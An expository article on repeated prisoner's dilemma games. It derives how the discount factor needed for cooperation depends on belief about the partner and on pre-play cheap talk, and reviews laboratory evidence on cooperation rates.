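# Pre-play cheap talk, belief about the partner, and the discount factor needed for cooperation in repeated games

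## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and costless messages

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. If the players expect to meet again, the temptation to defect weakens, because a player who defects now can lose the partner's cooperation later. How much it weakens depends on the weight the players put on later rounds, which game theorists call the discount factor.

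People who face such a choice can often talk first, though nothing forces them to keep their word. Whether such talk lets them cooperate at a lower discount factor matters for policing cartels. Andres (2024) points out in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* that antitrust policy distinguishes between rival firms that agree to keep prices high and firms that arrive at high prices without communicating, while economic theory mostly does not.

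### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each offered a deal to inform on the other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

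Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, when both cooperate and P, the punishment, when both defect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most work on the repeated game also assumes that 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

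In Andres's experiments, for example, T = 100, R = 90 and P = 80 points. S is 70 in one version of the game and 0 in the other. The table gives the points a player earns in one round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 90 | S = 70 or 0 |
| Player defects | T = 100 | P = 80 |

Defecting earns 100 points instead of 90 if the partner cooperates, and 80 instead of 70 or 0 if the partner defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and a player who wants points doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. Both players defect and get 80 each, though they would have earned 90 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

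The two versions differ only in how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector, which is 10 points when S is 70 and 80 points when S is 0. This difference does not change the prediction for a single round, because defection dominates in both versions.

### Repetition and the discount factor

Playing the game several times does not help players cooperate if both know which round is the last. In that round they face a one-shot dilemma and defect. In the round before, they know that both will defect next whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, requires a known last round, or at least a known upper limit on the number of rounds.

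The repeated game relevant here has no such limit. Its discount factor, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and can be interpreted in two ways. It can measure patience, so that a player values a point in the next round at δ times a point in this one. It can also be the probability that the game continues after each round. Both interpretations lead to the same calculation, because a payoff two rounds away is multiplied by δ² whether the player discounts it twice or the game has to continue twice for the player to receive it.

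Experimenters use the second reading because they can control a random draw but not subjects' patience. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette's (2016) survey of the experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a continuation probability of 0.75 gives four rounds on average. A supergame is one complete repeated game with the same partner, however long it lasts. Subjects usually play several supergames, with a new partner each time.

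A strategy for a supergame is a full plan for what to do in the first round and after each possible history of play. There are infinitely many strategies, but three recur throughout the literature.

- A player using always defect defects in every round, whatever has happened.
- A player using grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for ever.
- A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move.

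Tit-for-tat is the best known because it won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It is more forgiving than grim trigger, but the two play identically against the strategies on this list. They always cooperate with each other and with themselves, and against always defect they cooperate once and then defect for good. Theorists can therefore use grim trigger to represent conditional cooperation, and most of the theory of the required discount factor compares only grim trigger and always defect.

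### The lowest discount factor at which cooperation is an equilibrium

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who does the same earns R in every round, and the stream R + δR + δ²R + … adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns T in the first round. From then on the partner defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and the player earns P in every later round. Those later rounds are worth δP + δ²P + …, or δP/(1 − δ). Grim trigger is at least as good a reply as defecting when

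R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = δ_SPE.

The subscript stands for subgame-perfect equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy only has to be a best reply to the other along the path that play takes. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to be best replies after every possible history, including histories that never occur, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Grim trigger meets this requirement. After a defection both players defect for ever, and neither can do better by cooperating alone. Nor does a player gain by cooperating for a while and defecting later, because the end of the game is no nearer in round ten than in round one, so the comparison between cooperating and defecting is the same in each round.

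In the example, the threshold is (100 − 90)/(100 − 80) = 0.5. A defector gains 10 points at once and then loses 10 points, the gap between R and P, in each later round. At δ = 0.5 the expected number of later rounds is one, so the gain and loss cancel. At δ = 0.75 there are three later rounds on average, and grim trigger is worth 360 points against 340 for defecting. At δ = 0.4 defecting is worth more, at about 153 points against 150 for grim trigger.

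No punishment is harsher than grim trigger's, so below δ_SPE no pair of strategies can sustain cooperation in every round in equilibrium. But the calculation assumes that players care only about their own expected earnings. A player who dislikes exploiting a partner or breaking a promise effectively has different payoffs from the ones it uses.

S does not appear in the formula because a player who is sure that the partner will play grim trigger never expects to cooperate with a defector. δ_SPE is therefore 0.5 in both versions of the example, although the loss from cooperating with a defector is eight times as large in one as in the other.

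### Why a high enough discount factor does not settle the matter

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating in any round earns S instead of P and does not change the partner's later moves, so the best reply is to defect throughout, however patient the player is. The table gives a player's expected total for a supergame at δ = 0.75.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner plays always defect |
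|---|---|---|
| Player plays grim trigger | 360 | 310 if S = 70, 240 if S = 0 |
| Player plays always defect | 340 | 320 |

Neither grim trigger nor always defect dominates any longer, because each is the better reply to itself. The supergame has therefore become a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other, and both prefer to match on grim trigger. But a player who chooses grim trigger gains only 20 points if the partner does the same, and loses 10 or 80 if the partner does not.

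The game has other equilibria besides these two. The folk theorem holds that, if players are patient enough, some equilibrium supports any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure alone. Many patterns of partial cooperation meet this condition. To choose among the equilibria, economists have often assumed that players settle on one that is best for them jointly. Under that assumption, one would predict cooperation when the discount factor is above δ_SPE and defection when it is below.

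Experiments do not support that. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on games without talk and looked at the first round of the seventh supergame, when subjects already had some experience. Subjects cooperated only about half the time where δ was high enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, and about 14 percent of the time where it was too low. So δ_SPE marks where cooperation becomes possible and has some bearing on behaviour, but it does not determine whether two particular players who could cooperate will do so. They face strategic uncertainty, because each knows the payoffs and δ but not which strategy the other will play.

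### Cheap talk

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable but may affect what the listener believes. These messages change neither the payoffs nor the moves open to each player. Cheap talk therefore differs from a contract, which a court can enforce, and from a costly signal such as an expensive degree, which may be informative because not everyone would pay for it. Pre-play talk is cheap talk only before the first round of a supergame. Some experiments instead allow messages before every round, which gives players a chance to apologise or renegotiate.

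In theory, cheap talk does not change play in the one-shot dilemma. Whatever the players say, T still exceeds R and P still exceeds S, so defection still dominates. In the repeated game, talk could help players coordinate when the discount factor is above δ_SPE, because both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can then be equilibrium outcomes. But equilibrium theory does not predict that talk will help.

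The obstacle is the babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with a job applicant who tells an employer how able she is. If the employer ignores what she says, she may as well say anything, and if her words have no connection with her ability, the employer is right to ignore them. The same holds for two players about to begin a supergame at δ = 0.75. Both may announce that they will cooperate for as long as the other does, and then both may defect in every round, each responding optimally to the other. Every game with cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium, so adding talk never eliminates mutual defection as an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd that people who share a language would treat all of it as noise, though whether to believe a costless promise to cooperate is a harder question.

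Cheap talk does not change the threshold discount factor, (T − R)/(T − P). After talking, the players face the same repeated game they would have faced in silence, with the same payoffs and the same δ, and subgame perfection requires them to play an equilibrium of that game. Whatever the players say, steady mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium outcome if δ is below the threshold, and if δ is above it, cooperation was already an equilibrium outcome without talk.

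Messages can add only a way to choose jointly among equilibria that already exist. Two players could each call out "odd" or "even" and agree to play one equilibrium if the calls match and another if they differ. Their average payoffs may then fall between those of the two equilibria, which is why Agranov's survey chapter *Communication in Games* describes communication as weakly expanding the set of equilibrium outcomes. But if none of the equilibria includes steady cooperation, randomizing among them cannot produce it.

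The argument extends to messages sent in every round, if both players see the same record of play. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016) studied a game in which a chosen action sometimes flips by accident and players can state what they intended. Cheap talk does not enlarge the set of equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the public record. As they note, a prediction based on the most efficient of those equilibria is therefore that talk has no effect. The known exception is a game in which each player sees only a private, imperfect signal of the other's action, where talk can enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes.

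That leaves equilibrium selection, meaning which equilibrium the players end up in. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, observes that the usual selection criteria assign the same belief about the partner whether or not the players can talk, so the required discount factor is also the same. Talk can lower it only by changing that belief, and the argument that it does has three premises.

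The argument starts from the claim that cooperation depends on what a player believes the partner will do. A player whose discount factor is above δ_SPE cooperates if the partner seems likely enough to cooperate too, and the discount factor needed falls as that seems more likely. If this is right, cutting S from 70 to 0 should discourage cooperation between players who doubt each other, even though δ_SPE stays at 0.5.

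Messages must also change a player's belief about the partner. This is difficult because a player who intends to defect earns 100 instead of 80 in the first round if the partner cooperates, and so has an incentive to make the same promise as an honest player.

The last premise is that talk raises cooperation by changing belief. After talking, people might cooperate more and also expect more cooperation, without the expectation being the cause. For instance, a player who hates to break a promise may cooperate after making one while trusting the partner no more than before. Talk would then work by changing what the player wants, and a formula that holds the payoffs fixed and varies only the belief would be the wrong explanation for the fall in the required discount factor.

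## How the required discount factor depends on belief about the partner

The equilibrium threshold, δ_SPE, applies to a player who is certain that the partner will play grim trigger. Most players are less certain, so they need a higher discount factor for cooperation to be worth trying.

Suppose a player believes the partner will play grim trigger with probability p and always defect with probability 1 − p, and must choose between the same two strategies. The belief-dependent threshold, δ*(p), is the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger earns at least as much on average as always defect.

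### Deriving the threshold

The table gives a player's expected total for a supergame in each of the four possible pairings.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner plays always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays grim trigger | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| Player plays always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

When a grim-trigger player meets one who always defects, the grim-trigger player gets S in the first round and the defector gets T. Both then defect in every later round and earn P each time.

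The player weights each column by its probability. Grim trigger is at least as good as always defect when

pR/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)[S + δP/(1 − δ)] ≥ p[T + δP/(1 − δ)] + (1 − p)P/(1 − δ).

Putting the later rounds on the left and the first round on the right gives

pδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

The right-hand side is the expected loss from cooperating in the first round, which is T − R if the partner cooperates and P − S if the partner defects. The left-hand side is the expected gain from later rounds. A cooperator gains R − P in each of them, but only if the partner is playing grim trigger.

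Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ [p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)] / [p(T − P) + (1 − p)(P − S)] = δ*(p).

Andres derives the same expression and recovers two familiar thresholds from it. At p = 1 every term in P − S disappears, which leaves (T − R)/(T − P), or δ_SPE. At p = 0.5 the weights cancel, and the result is the risk-dominance threshold,

δ_RD = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

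As p approaches 0, the numerator and denominator both approach P − S, so the threshold approaches 1. It stays below 1 for any positive p, because the player loses P − S only once but may gain R − P in every later round. A player who sees even a small chance that the partner is playing grim trigger would therefore cooperate if the game were likely enough to go on for long.

Between these extremes the threshold always falls as p rises. To see why, divide the numerator and denominator by p:

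δ*(p) = [(T − R) + x] / [(T − P) + x], where x = (P − S)(1 − p)/p.

Belief now enters only through x, which shrinks as p grows. The numerator is smaller than the denominator, because R exceeds P, and taking the same amount from both makes such a fraction smaller. Calculus gives the slope as

−(R − P)(P − S) / [p(T − P) + (1 − p)(P − S)]²,

which is negative in every prisoner's dilemma, since R > P > S.

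### The threshold in the example

In the running example, T = 100, R = 90, P = 80, and S is either 70 or 0. The table gives the threshold at several beliefs.

| Belief p | δ*(p) with S = 70 | δ*(p) with S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When S = 70, a player who cooperates in the first round earns 10 points less than by defecting, whatever the partner does, because T − R and P − S are both 10. Belief about the partner then affects only how likely the player thinks they are to recover those points later. When S = 0, the loss is 10 points if the partner cooperates and 80 if the partner defects, so a player who is more confident that the partner will cooperate also expects a smaller first-round loss.

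Andres assigns p = 0.5 to players who cannot talk and p = 0.9 to players who can. The second value is based on the median belief that subjects reported after talking, which was about 0.9. If talk raises belief by that much, the required discount factor falls from 0.67 to 0.53 in one version of the game and from 0.90 to 0.65 in the other. The fall is larger in the version where a player loses more by cooperating with a partner who defects.

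### The lowest belief that justifies cooperating

Experimenters usually fix δ, and then it is more natural to ask how confident a player has to be. Solving the same inequality for p gives the minimum belief,

p*(δ) = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [(1 − δ)(P − S) + δ(T − P) − (T − R)].

At δ = 0.75 and S = 70, the numerator is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the denominator is 2.5 + 15 − 10 = 7.5, so the minimum belief is 1/3. With S = 0, the numerator rises to 20 and the denominator to 25, so the minimum belief is 0.8. A player who thinks the two strategies are equally likely should therefore cooperate when S = 70 and defect when S = 0, although δ_SPE is 0.5 in both cases.

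The minimum belief is 1 when δ equals δ_SPE. Below δ_SPE, no belief can justify cooperating, because defecting yields a higher payoff even against a partner who is certain to play grim trigger. The formula therefore gives impossible values, such as 1.5 at δ = 0.4 with S = 70. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) follows the usual convention of setting p* to 1 throughout this range.

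The minimum belief falls steadily as δ rises above δ_SPE. With S = 0, it is 0.94 at δ = 0.6, 0.5 at δ = 0.9 and 0.31 at δ = 0.95, and it approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. Roger Myerson proved a version of this limit in 1991 using tit-for-tat instead of grim trigger, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) note in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

Researchers call p* the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. In a large population where people meet at random and gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more, always defect takes over if the share playing grim trigger starts below p*, and grim trigger takes over if that share starts above p*. The basin is the range of starting shares that lead to defection.

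The margin by which δ exceeds δ_SPE is a simpler measure of how favourable a game is to cooperation, but it can rank games differently from p*. Two games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, both with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, illustrate this. The first had R = 48 and δ = 0.5, which is 0.42 above its δ_SPE of 0.08. The second had R = 40 and δ = 0.75, which is 0.35 above its δ_SPE of 0.40. The first game has the larger margin, yet a player needs a belief of 0.38 to cooperate in it, compared with 0.27 in the second. The margin leaves out the loss from meeting a defector, which matters more when the game is likely to end soon.

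### The repeated game as a stag hunt

The repeated game has the form of a stag hunt when it is reduced to two strategies. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the best choice if the other hunter joins in, but a lone stag hunter catches nothing. Vespa and colleagues credit Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo with applying this form to the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

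At δ = 0.75, grim trigger earns 20 points more than always defecting if the partner plays grim trigger. If the partner always defects, grim trigger earns 80 points less when S = 0 and 10 points less when S = 70. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good a choice when 20p ≥ 80(1 − p) for S = 0, or 20p ≥ 10(1 − p) for S = 70, which again gives minimum beliefs of 0.8 and 1/3.

An equilibrium of such a game is risk dominant if its strategy is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Mutual grim trigger is risk dominant at S = 70 and mutual defection at S = 0, though both players would earn more from mutual grim trigger in either case. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Spagnolo and Blonski, found that for a substantial range of payoffs and discount factors, no cooperative equilibrium is risk dominant.

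A doubtful player need not treat the two strategies as equally likely, so the probability of one half can look arbitrary. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance in 1988, justified it differently, and *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) adapts their argument to the repeated game. Suppose Ann does not know how much Bob trusts her and regards every value of his belief between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bob plays grim trigger if his belief is above p*, so Ann expects him to do so with probability 1 − p*. She should then play grim trigger herself if 1 − p* is at least p*, that is, if p* is at most one half.

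In the example with S = 70, Ann expects Bob to play grim trigger with probability 2/3. She needs a probability of only 1/3 to cooperate, so she cooperates. With S = 0, she expects him to play grim trigger with probability 0.2 but needs 0.8, so she defects. In both cases, the criterion gives the same answer as a belief of one half would, although Ann's belief is not one half.

Blonski and Spagnolo could not apply Harsanyi and Selten's general theory unchanged. Its method for adjusting beliefs works only when equilibria are isolated, which they are not in an infinitely repeated game. The theory also favors the equilibrium with the higher payoff for both players when that conflicts with risk dominance. Mutual cooperation has the higher payoff whenever it is an equilibrium, so under the original theory S would not affect which equilibrium players choose. δ_RD therefore rests on the assumption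 that players care about the risk of being exploited, which only experiments can test.

### When the sucker's payoff matters most

The loss from being exploited, P − S, affects the threshold at every belief strictly between 0 and 1. Increasing that loss by one point raises δ*(p) at the rate

p(1 − p)(R − P) / [p(T − P) + (1 − p)(P − S)]².

The factor 1 − p makes this zero at p = 1, which is why S does not appear in δ_SPE. The factor p also makes it zero at p = 0. A player who is sure that the partner will defect has no reason to cooperate at any discount factor, whether they would lose 10 points or 80 by cooperating.

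Andres remarks that the effect of S on the threshold shrinks as belief rises. Since the effect is zero at both ends and positive in between, that cannot be true over the whole range. Setting the derivative of the rate with respect to p to zero puts its peak at

p = (P − S)/(T − S).

The effect of a small change in S grows with belief up to that point and shrinks beyond it. With S = 70 the peak is at p = 1/3, so the remark is right for any player who thinks the partner is at least 50% likely to play grim trigger. With S = 0 the peak is at p = 0.8, so the remark is wrong for beliefs between 0.5 and 0.8. The effect of S is always greatest where the threshold is halfway between δ_SPE and 1. That halfway point is 0.75 in this example, so the two peaks equal the minimum beliefs at δ = 0.75.

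When S falls from 70 to 0, the threshold rises by 0.08 at p = 0.1, 0.24 near p = 0.6 and 0.13 at p = 0.9.

Andres cites joint work with Lisa Bruttel and Juri Nithammer for a proof, but that work contains the more complicated result. In *Payoffs, Beliefs, and Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Andres, Bruttel and Nithammer (2024) describe a plan for an experiment that assigns beliefs to its subjects. They predict that when S falls from 45 to 25, with T = 80, R = 75 and P = 50, the threshold will rise by 0.24 at p = 0.1, by 0.26 at p = 0.5 and by 0.06 at p = 0.9. They give the same explanation for this pattern, that extremely pessimistic players would not cooperate anyway.

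The gain from exploiting a cooperator, by contrast, matters more the more a player trusts the partner, because a trusting player expects to have a cooperator to exploit. Raising T from 80 to 100 in the same game should raise the threshold by 0.07, 0.26 and 0.32 at the three beliefs.

Andres's main prediction still holds despite the error. Lowering S from 70 to 0 changes the required discount factor by 0.23 when p = 0.5, but by only 0.13 when p = 0.9. If talk leaves players with some doubt about their partners, S should still affect cooperation after talk, but less than it does without talk.

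### Two meanings of "the discount factor needed"

The required discount factor can mean the one needed for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, or the one needed for cooperation to be a particular player's better choice. The equilibrium condition depends only on T, R, P and δ, not on belief. At δ = 0.75, mutual grim trigger is still an equilibrium even if the two players deeply distrust each other and don't play it.

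A player's own choice depends on what they believe about the partner. With S = 0 and δ = 0.75, a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect needs a discount factor of at least 0.90 to cooperate, so they defect. If talk raises the probability they assign to grim trigger to 0.9, they need only 0.65, so they cooperate. Talk can therefore lower the discount factor at which a player chooses to cooperate, but it does not lower the one required for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

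The two meanings are easy to confuse because they give the same number at p = 1. Andres writes that cooperation follows δ_SPE if and only if talk removes all uncertainty. This claim is about what players choose when they are certain of each other. δ_SPE is also the discount factor below which mutual grim trigger is not an equilibrium, and that holds whether or not the players are certain of each other.

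δ*(p) also does not require beliefs to be correct. Suppose two players both hold p = 0.5 at δ = 0.75 with S = 70. Grim trigger is the better reply for each, so both play it with certainty, and each has underestimated how likely the other was to do so. In equilibrium, their beliefs would have to match their partner's actual behavior. The threshold describes what each player does on entering the game, before experience can correct their beliefs.

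Under the formula, a single player switches abruptly from defection to cooperation as δ crosses the threshold. A group will usually respond more gradually because its members hold different beliefs. At a given δ, everyone with a belief above p*(δ) cooperates. If beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two thirds of players would cooperate at δ = 0.75 with S = 70, and one fifth with S = 0. This variation in beliefs is one way to justify treating a lower threshold as a sign that cooperation is more likely, a common practice that Andres follows. A small rise in belief could also have a large effect on cooperation if many players were just below p*(δ), and almost none if they were far from it.

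### What the two-strategy model leaves out

A real partner could follow any of infinitely many strategies. In a later version of *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues call the restriction to grim trigger and always defect a "stark assumption". Experimental evidence gives the assumption some support. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, always defect and tit-for-tat alone could account for 80 percent of experienced subjects' choices.

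Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat leaves the formula unchanged, because the two play identically in all of these pairings. Grim trigger is also the safest way to attempt cooperation when the partner may always defect, since it gives up after a single loss. A player who tolerates one defection and gives up only after the second loses P − S twice. At δ = 0.75, this raises the minimum belief from 0.33 to 0.47 when S = 70, and from 0.80 to 0.88 when S = 0. In this respect δ*(p) is a lower bound, since strategies that tolerate more defections require a stronger belief that the partner will cooperate.

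Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, however, a player can also defect, accept S in the next round to restore cooperation, and then defect again. Alternating in this way beats steady cooperation when δ is below (T − R)/(R − S). In the running example this threshold is never above δ_SPE, so alternating does not beat steady cooperation when δ is at least δ_SPE.

Alternating between defection and cooperation can earn more than steady cooperation against a tit-for-tat player in the game that Andres, Bruttel and Nithammer use to study a high gain from defection, where T = 100, R = 75, P = 50 and S = 45. This holds up to δ = 0.83, although δ_SPE is only 0.5. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation earns about 188 points, always defecting 175, and alternating 198. The two-strategy formula leaves out alternating, so it favors cooperation for anyone confident enough that their partner plays tit-for-tat,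 even though alternating would earn more.

The mix of partners matters as well. Suppose that some of them always cooperate, whatever happens. Against such a partner, always defect earns T in every round and grim trigger earns only R. Let q be the probability of meeting an unconditional cooperator and r the probability of meeting someone who always defects, with p still the probability of grim trigger. Grim trigger is then the better reply when

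p[δ(T − P) − (T − R)] ≥ r(1 − δ)(P − S) + q(T − R).

A player has a reason to defect against a partner who always cooperates, just as against one who always defects. At δ = 0.75 with S = 70, a player who is certain that the partner will not always defect should still defect if the chance that the partner always cooperates is above one third. Andres estimates that 23 percent of the subjects who could talk in that version always cooperated, with a standard error of 13 points, so the true share could plausibly be above one third.

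For the same reason, the required discount factor depends on what a player believes about the partner's whole strategy, not just the first move. Andres asked subjects how likely the partner was to cooperate in the first round and used the answer as a proxy for p. But two players who both answer 0.9 when S = 70 can need different discount factors to cooperate. If one expects grim trigger with probability 0.9 and always defect with probability 0.1, that player needs a discount factor of at least 0.53. If the other expects grim trigger with probability 0.5, unconditional cooperation with probability 0.4 and always defect with probability 0.1, that player needs at least 0.91. At δ = 0.75, the first should cooperate and the second should defect.

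The proxy can also understate the case for cooperating. Some players defect in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Someone certain of meeting such a player would put the chance of the partner cooperating in the first round at zero. Yet at δ = 0.75 with S = 70, they would earn 340 points by cooperating throughout and 320 by always defecting. With S = 0, cooperating throughout would earn only 270.

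## Evidence that belief governs cooperation when players cannot talk

If belief governs cooperation, lowering S should make people cooperate less even when δ_SPE stays the same. Games without messages allow a clean test because players can't change each other's expectations by talking beforehand.

### Changing only the sucker's payoff

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived δ_RD without assuming a belief of one half. They set out axioms that a rule for choosing between equilibria should satisfy, and showed that only one threshold satisfies them all. That threshold equals δ_RD and is always above δ_SPE. In their experiment, cooperation matched the prediction of δ_RD when it differed from that of δ_SPE.

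Two of their games, once rescaled, are the two versions of the running example at δ = 0.75. The pooled data in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey include two more games from other laboratories with the same δ and the same δ_SPE of 0.5. The table rescales all four to T = 100, R = 90 and P = 80, and gives the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame.

| S | Minimum belief | Subjects | Cooperated |
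|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5 | 0.11 | 56 | 59% |
| 75 | 0.20 | 114 | 54% |
| 70 | 0.33 | 42 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20 | 0% |

Nobody cooperated when S was 0, although mutual grim trigger was also an equilibrium in that game. The laboratories used different instructions and subject pools, which could account for some of the smaller differences. The 20 subjects in the last row also came from a single session, so they could have learned to defect from one another. Still, δ_SPE gives no reason to expect any decline in cooperation.

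Two other games in the pooled data have the same δ_RD, 0.8, but different values of δ_SPE. Both have R = 90 and P = 80. The first has T = 110 and S = 60, which gives a δ_SPE of 0.67, and the second has T = 95 and S = 45, which gives 0.33. At δ = 0.875, 35 percent of subjects cooperated in the first game and 30 percent in the second, so cooperation was no higher in the game with the much lower δ_SPE.

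At δ = 0.75, however, the figures were 32 and 5 percent, which the minimum belief does not explain. The minimum belief is 0.67 in the first game and 0.58 in the second, so cooperation should have been slightly easier in the second. The 5 percent is one person out of 20, so the result may be due to chance. People may also expect less cooperation from others when a player who is exploited loses a lot. S would then affect how likely a player thinks cooperation is, as well as the minimum belief the player needs.

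Adding players is another way to increase doubt without changing δ_SPE. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had subjects play in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Payoffs did not vary with group size when everyone cooperated, everyone defected, only one player defected, or only one player cooperated. This held δ_SPE constant, yet cooperation fell as groups grew, which they attribute to strategic uncertainty. A player who thinks each partner is independently 90 percent likely to play grim trigger would put the chance that all partners play it at 90 percent in a pair, but 43 percent in a group of nine.

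### How closely cooperation follows the minimum belief

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) varied R and δ instead of S. Their subjects, 266 students at New York University, each played between 23 and 77 supergames, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 throughout. The last two columns show how often subjects cooperated in the first round.

| R | δ | Minimum belief | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
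| 32 | 0.5 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

Across all supergames, cooperation almost always rose as the minimum belief fell. Subjects also cooperated more in the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 than in the game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5, as the minimum belief predicts, even though δ exceeds δ_SPE by more in the game with R = 48.

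In the first supergame the pattern is much weaker. A third of subjects cooperated when R = 32 and δ = 0.5, where no belief about the partner could justify it on earnings alone. Subjects seem to have needed experience of both the game and each other. In every treatment, subjects whose last partner had opened with cooperation were more likely to cooperate with the next partner, by 7 to 34 percentage points, as one would expect if they were revising their estimate of how many people cooperate. In most treatments they also cooperated more after a long supergame, which has nothing to do with trust and suggests that they were still learning how long a game was likely to last.

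Experience did not always lead to cooperation, even when cooperation was an equilibrium. In the two games where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the cooperation rate fell from 31 percent early in the sessions to 22 percent late. In the three games where it was risk dominant, the rate rose from 47 to 71 percent, but three of the nine sessions ended with less cooperation than they began with.

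The larger set of experiments in the survey gives a similar result. By the fifteenth supergame, 63 percent of subjects cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant and 20 percent where it was not. So more than a third defected in games where a belief of one half was enough to justify cooperating. Among the risk-dominant games, cooperation was about 11 percentage points higher when the minimum belief needed to justify it was 0.1 lower. Among the other games, the minimum belief made no clear difference, and cooperation was about as rare as in one-shot games.

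These results fit a spread of beliefs better than a single belief of one half, under which everyone would switch at δ_RD. But an even spread would give cooperation rates of 67 percent with S = 70 and 20 percent with S = 0, and the actual rates were 40 percent and zero. Either many subjects were pessimistic or they wanted more assurance than the formula requires. We cannot tell from cooperation rates alone which explanation is right, or whether the minimum belief is the best index. The margin by which δ exceeds δ_RD predicts cooperation about as well, and its correlation with the minimum belief across the existing experiments is −0.92.

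Generosity is a less likely explanation for who cooperates. In one of the experiments Dal Bó and Fréchette review, Anna Dreber and colleagues also had subjects divide money with a stranger who had no say. Subjects who gave more cooperated more in repeated games where cooperation was not an equilibrium, but not in games where it was. When asked why they cooperated, most subjects said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run.

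### What players say they expect

A more direct approach is to ask subjects what they believe. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) used T = 63, R = 51, P = 39 and S = 22 with δ = 0.875, which gives a minimum belief of only 0.19. Subjects first played four supergames with no mention of beliefs, so that the questions would not influence how they approached the game. In every round after that, they chose a move and then stated the chance, from 0 to 100, that their partner had cooperated. The closer the answer was to the partner's actual move, the more likely the subject was to win a prize, under a rule that made honest reporting optimal whatever the subject's attitude to risk.

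Over the first eight rounds of the later supergames, the average stated belief was within two percentage points of the actual cooperation rate. In the first round, though, slightly more than 80 percent of subjects cooperated while the average subject expected about 70 percent, an underestimate of 11 points. Subjects became more optimistic over the session, but the gap did not narrow because cooperation rose too.

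Of the subjects who thought cooperation less likely than not in the first round, 39 percent cooperated, compared with 94 percent of those who thought it more likely than not. This difference is in the direction the formula predicts, but it doesn't test the formula's cut-off, because subjects who put the probability of cooperation at 0.3 or 0.4 should also cooperate in this game.

Aoyagi and colleagues then estimated what subjects believed about whole strategies. They grouped subjects by the strategy that best matched their moves, and used the beliefs subjects stated in successive rounds to infer which strategies each group expected to meet. For example, someone who expects a partner to keep cooperating after being exploited must think the partner is forgiving. The method assumes everyone in a group has the same beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule.

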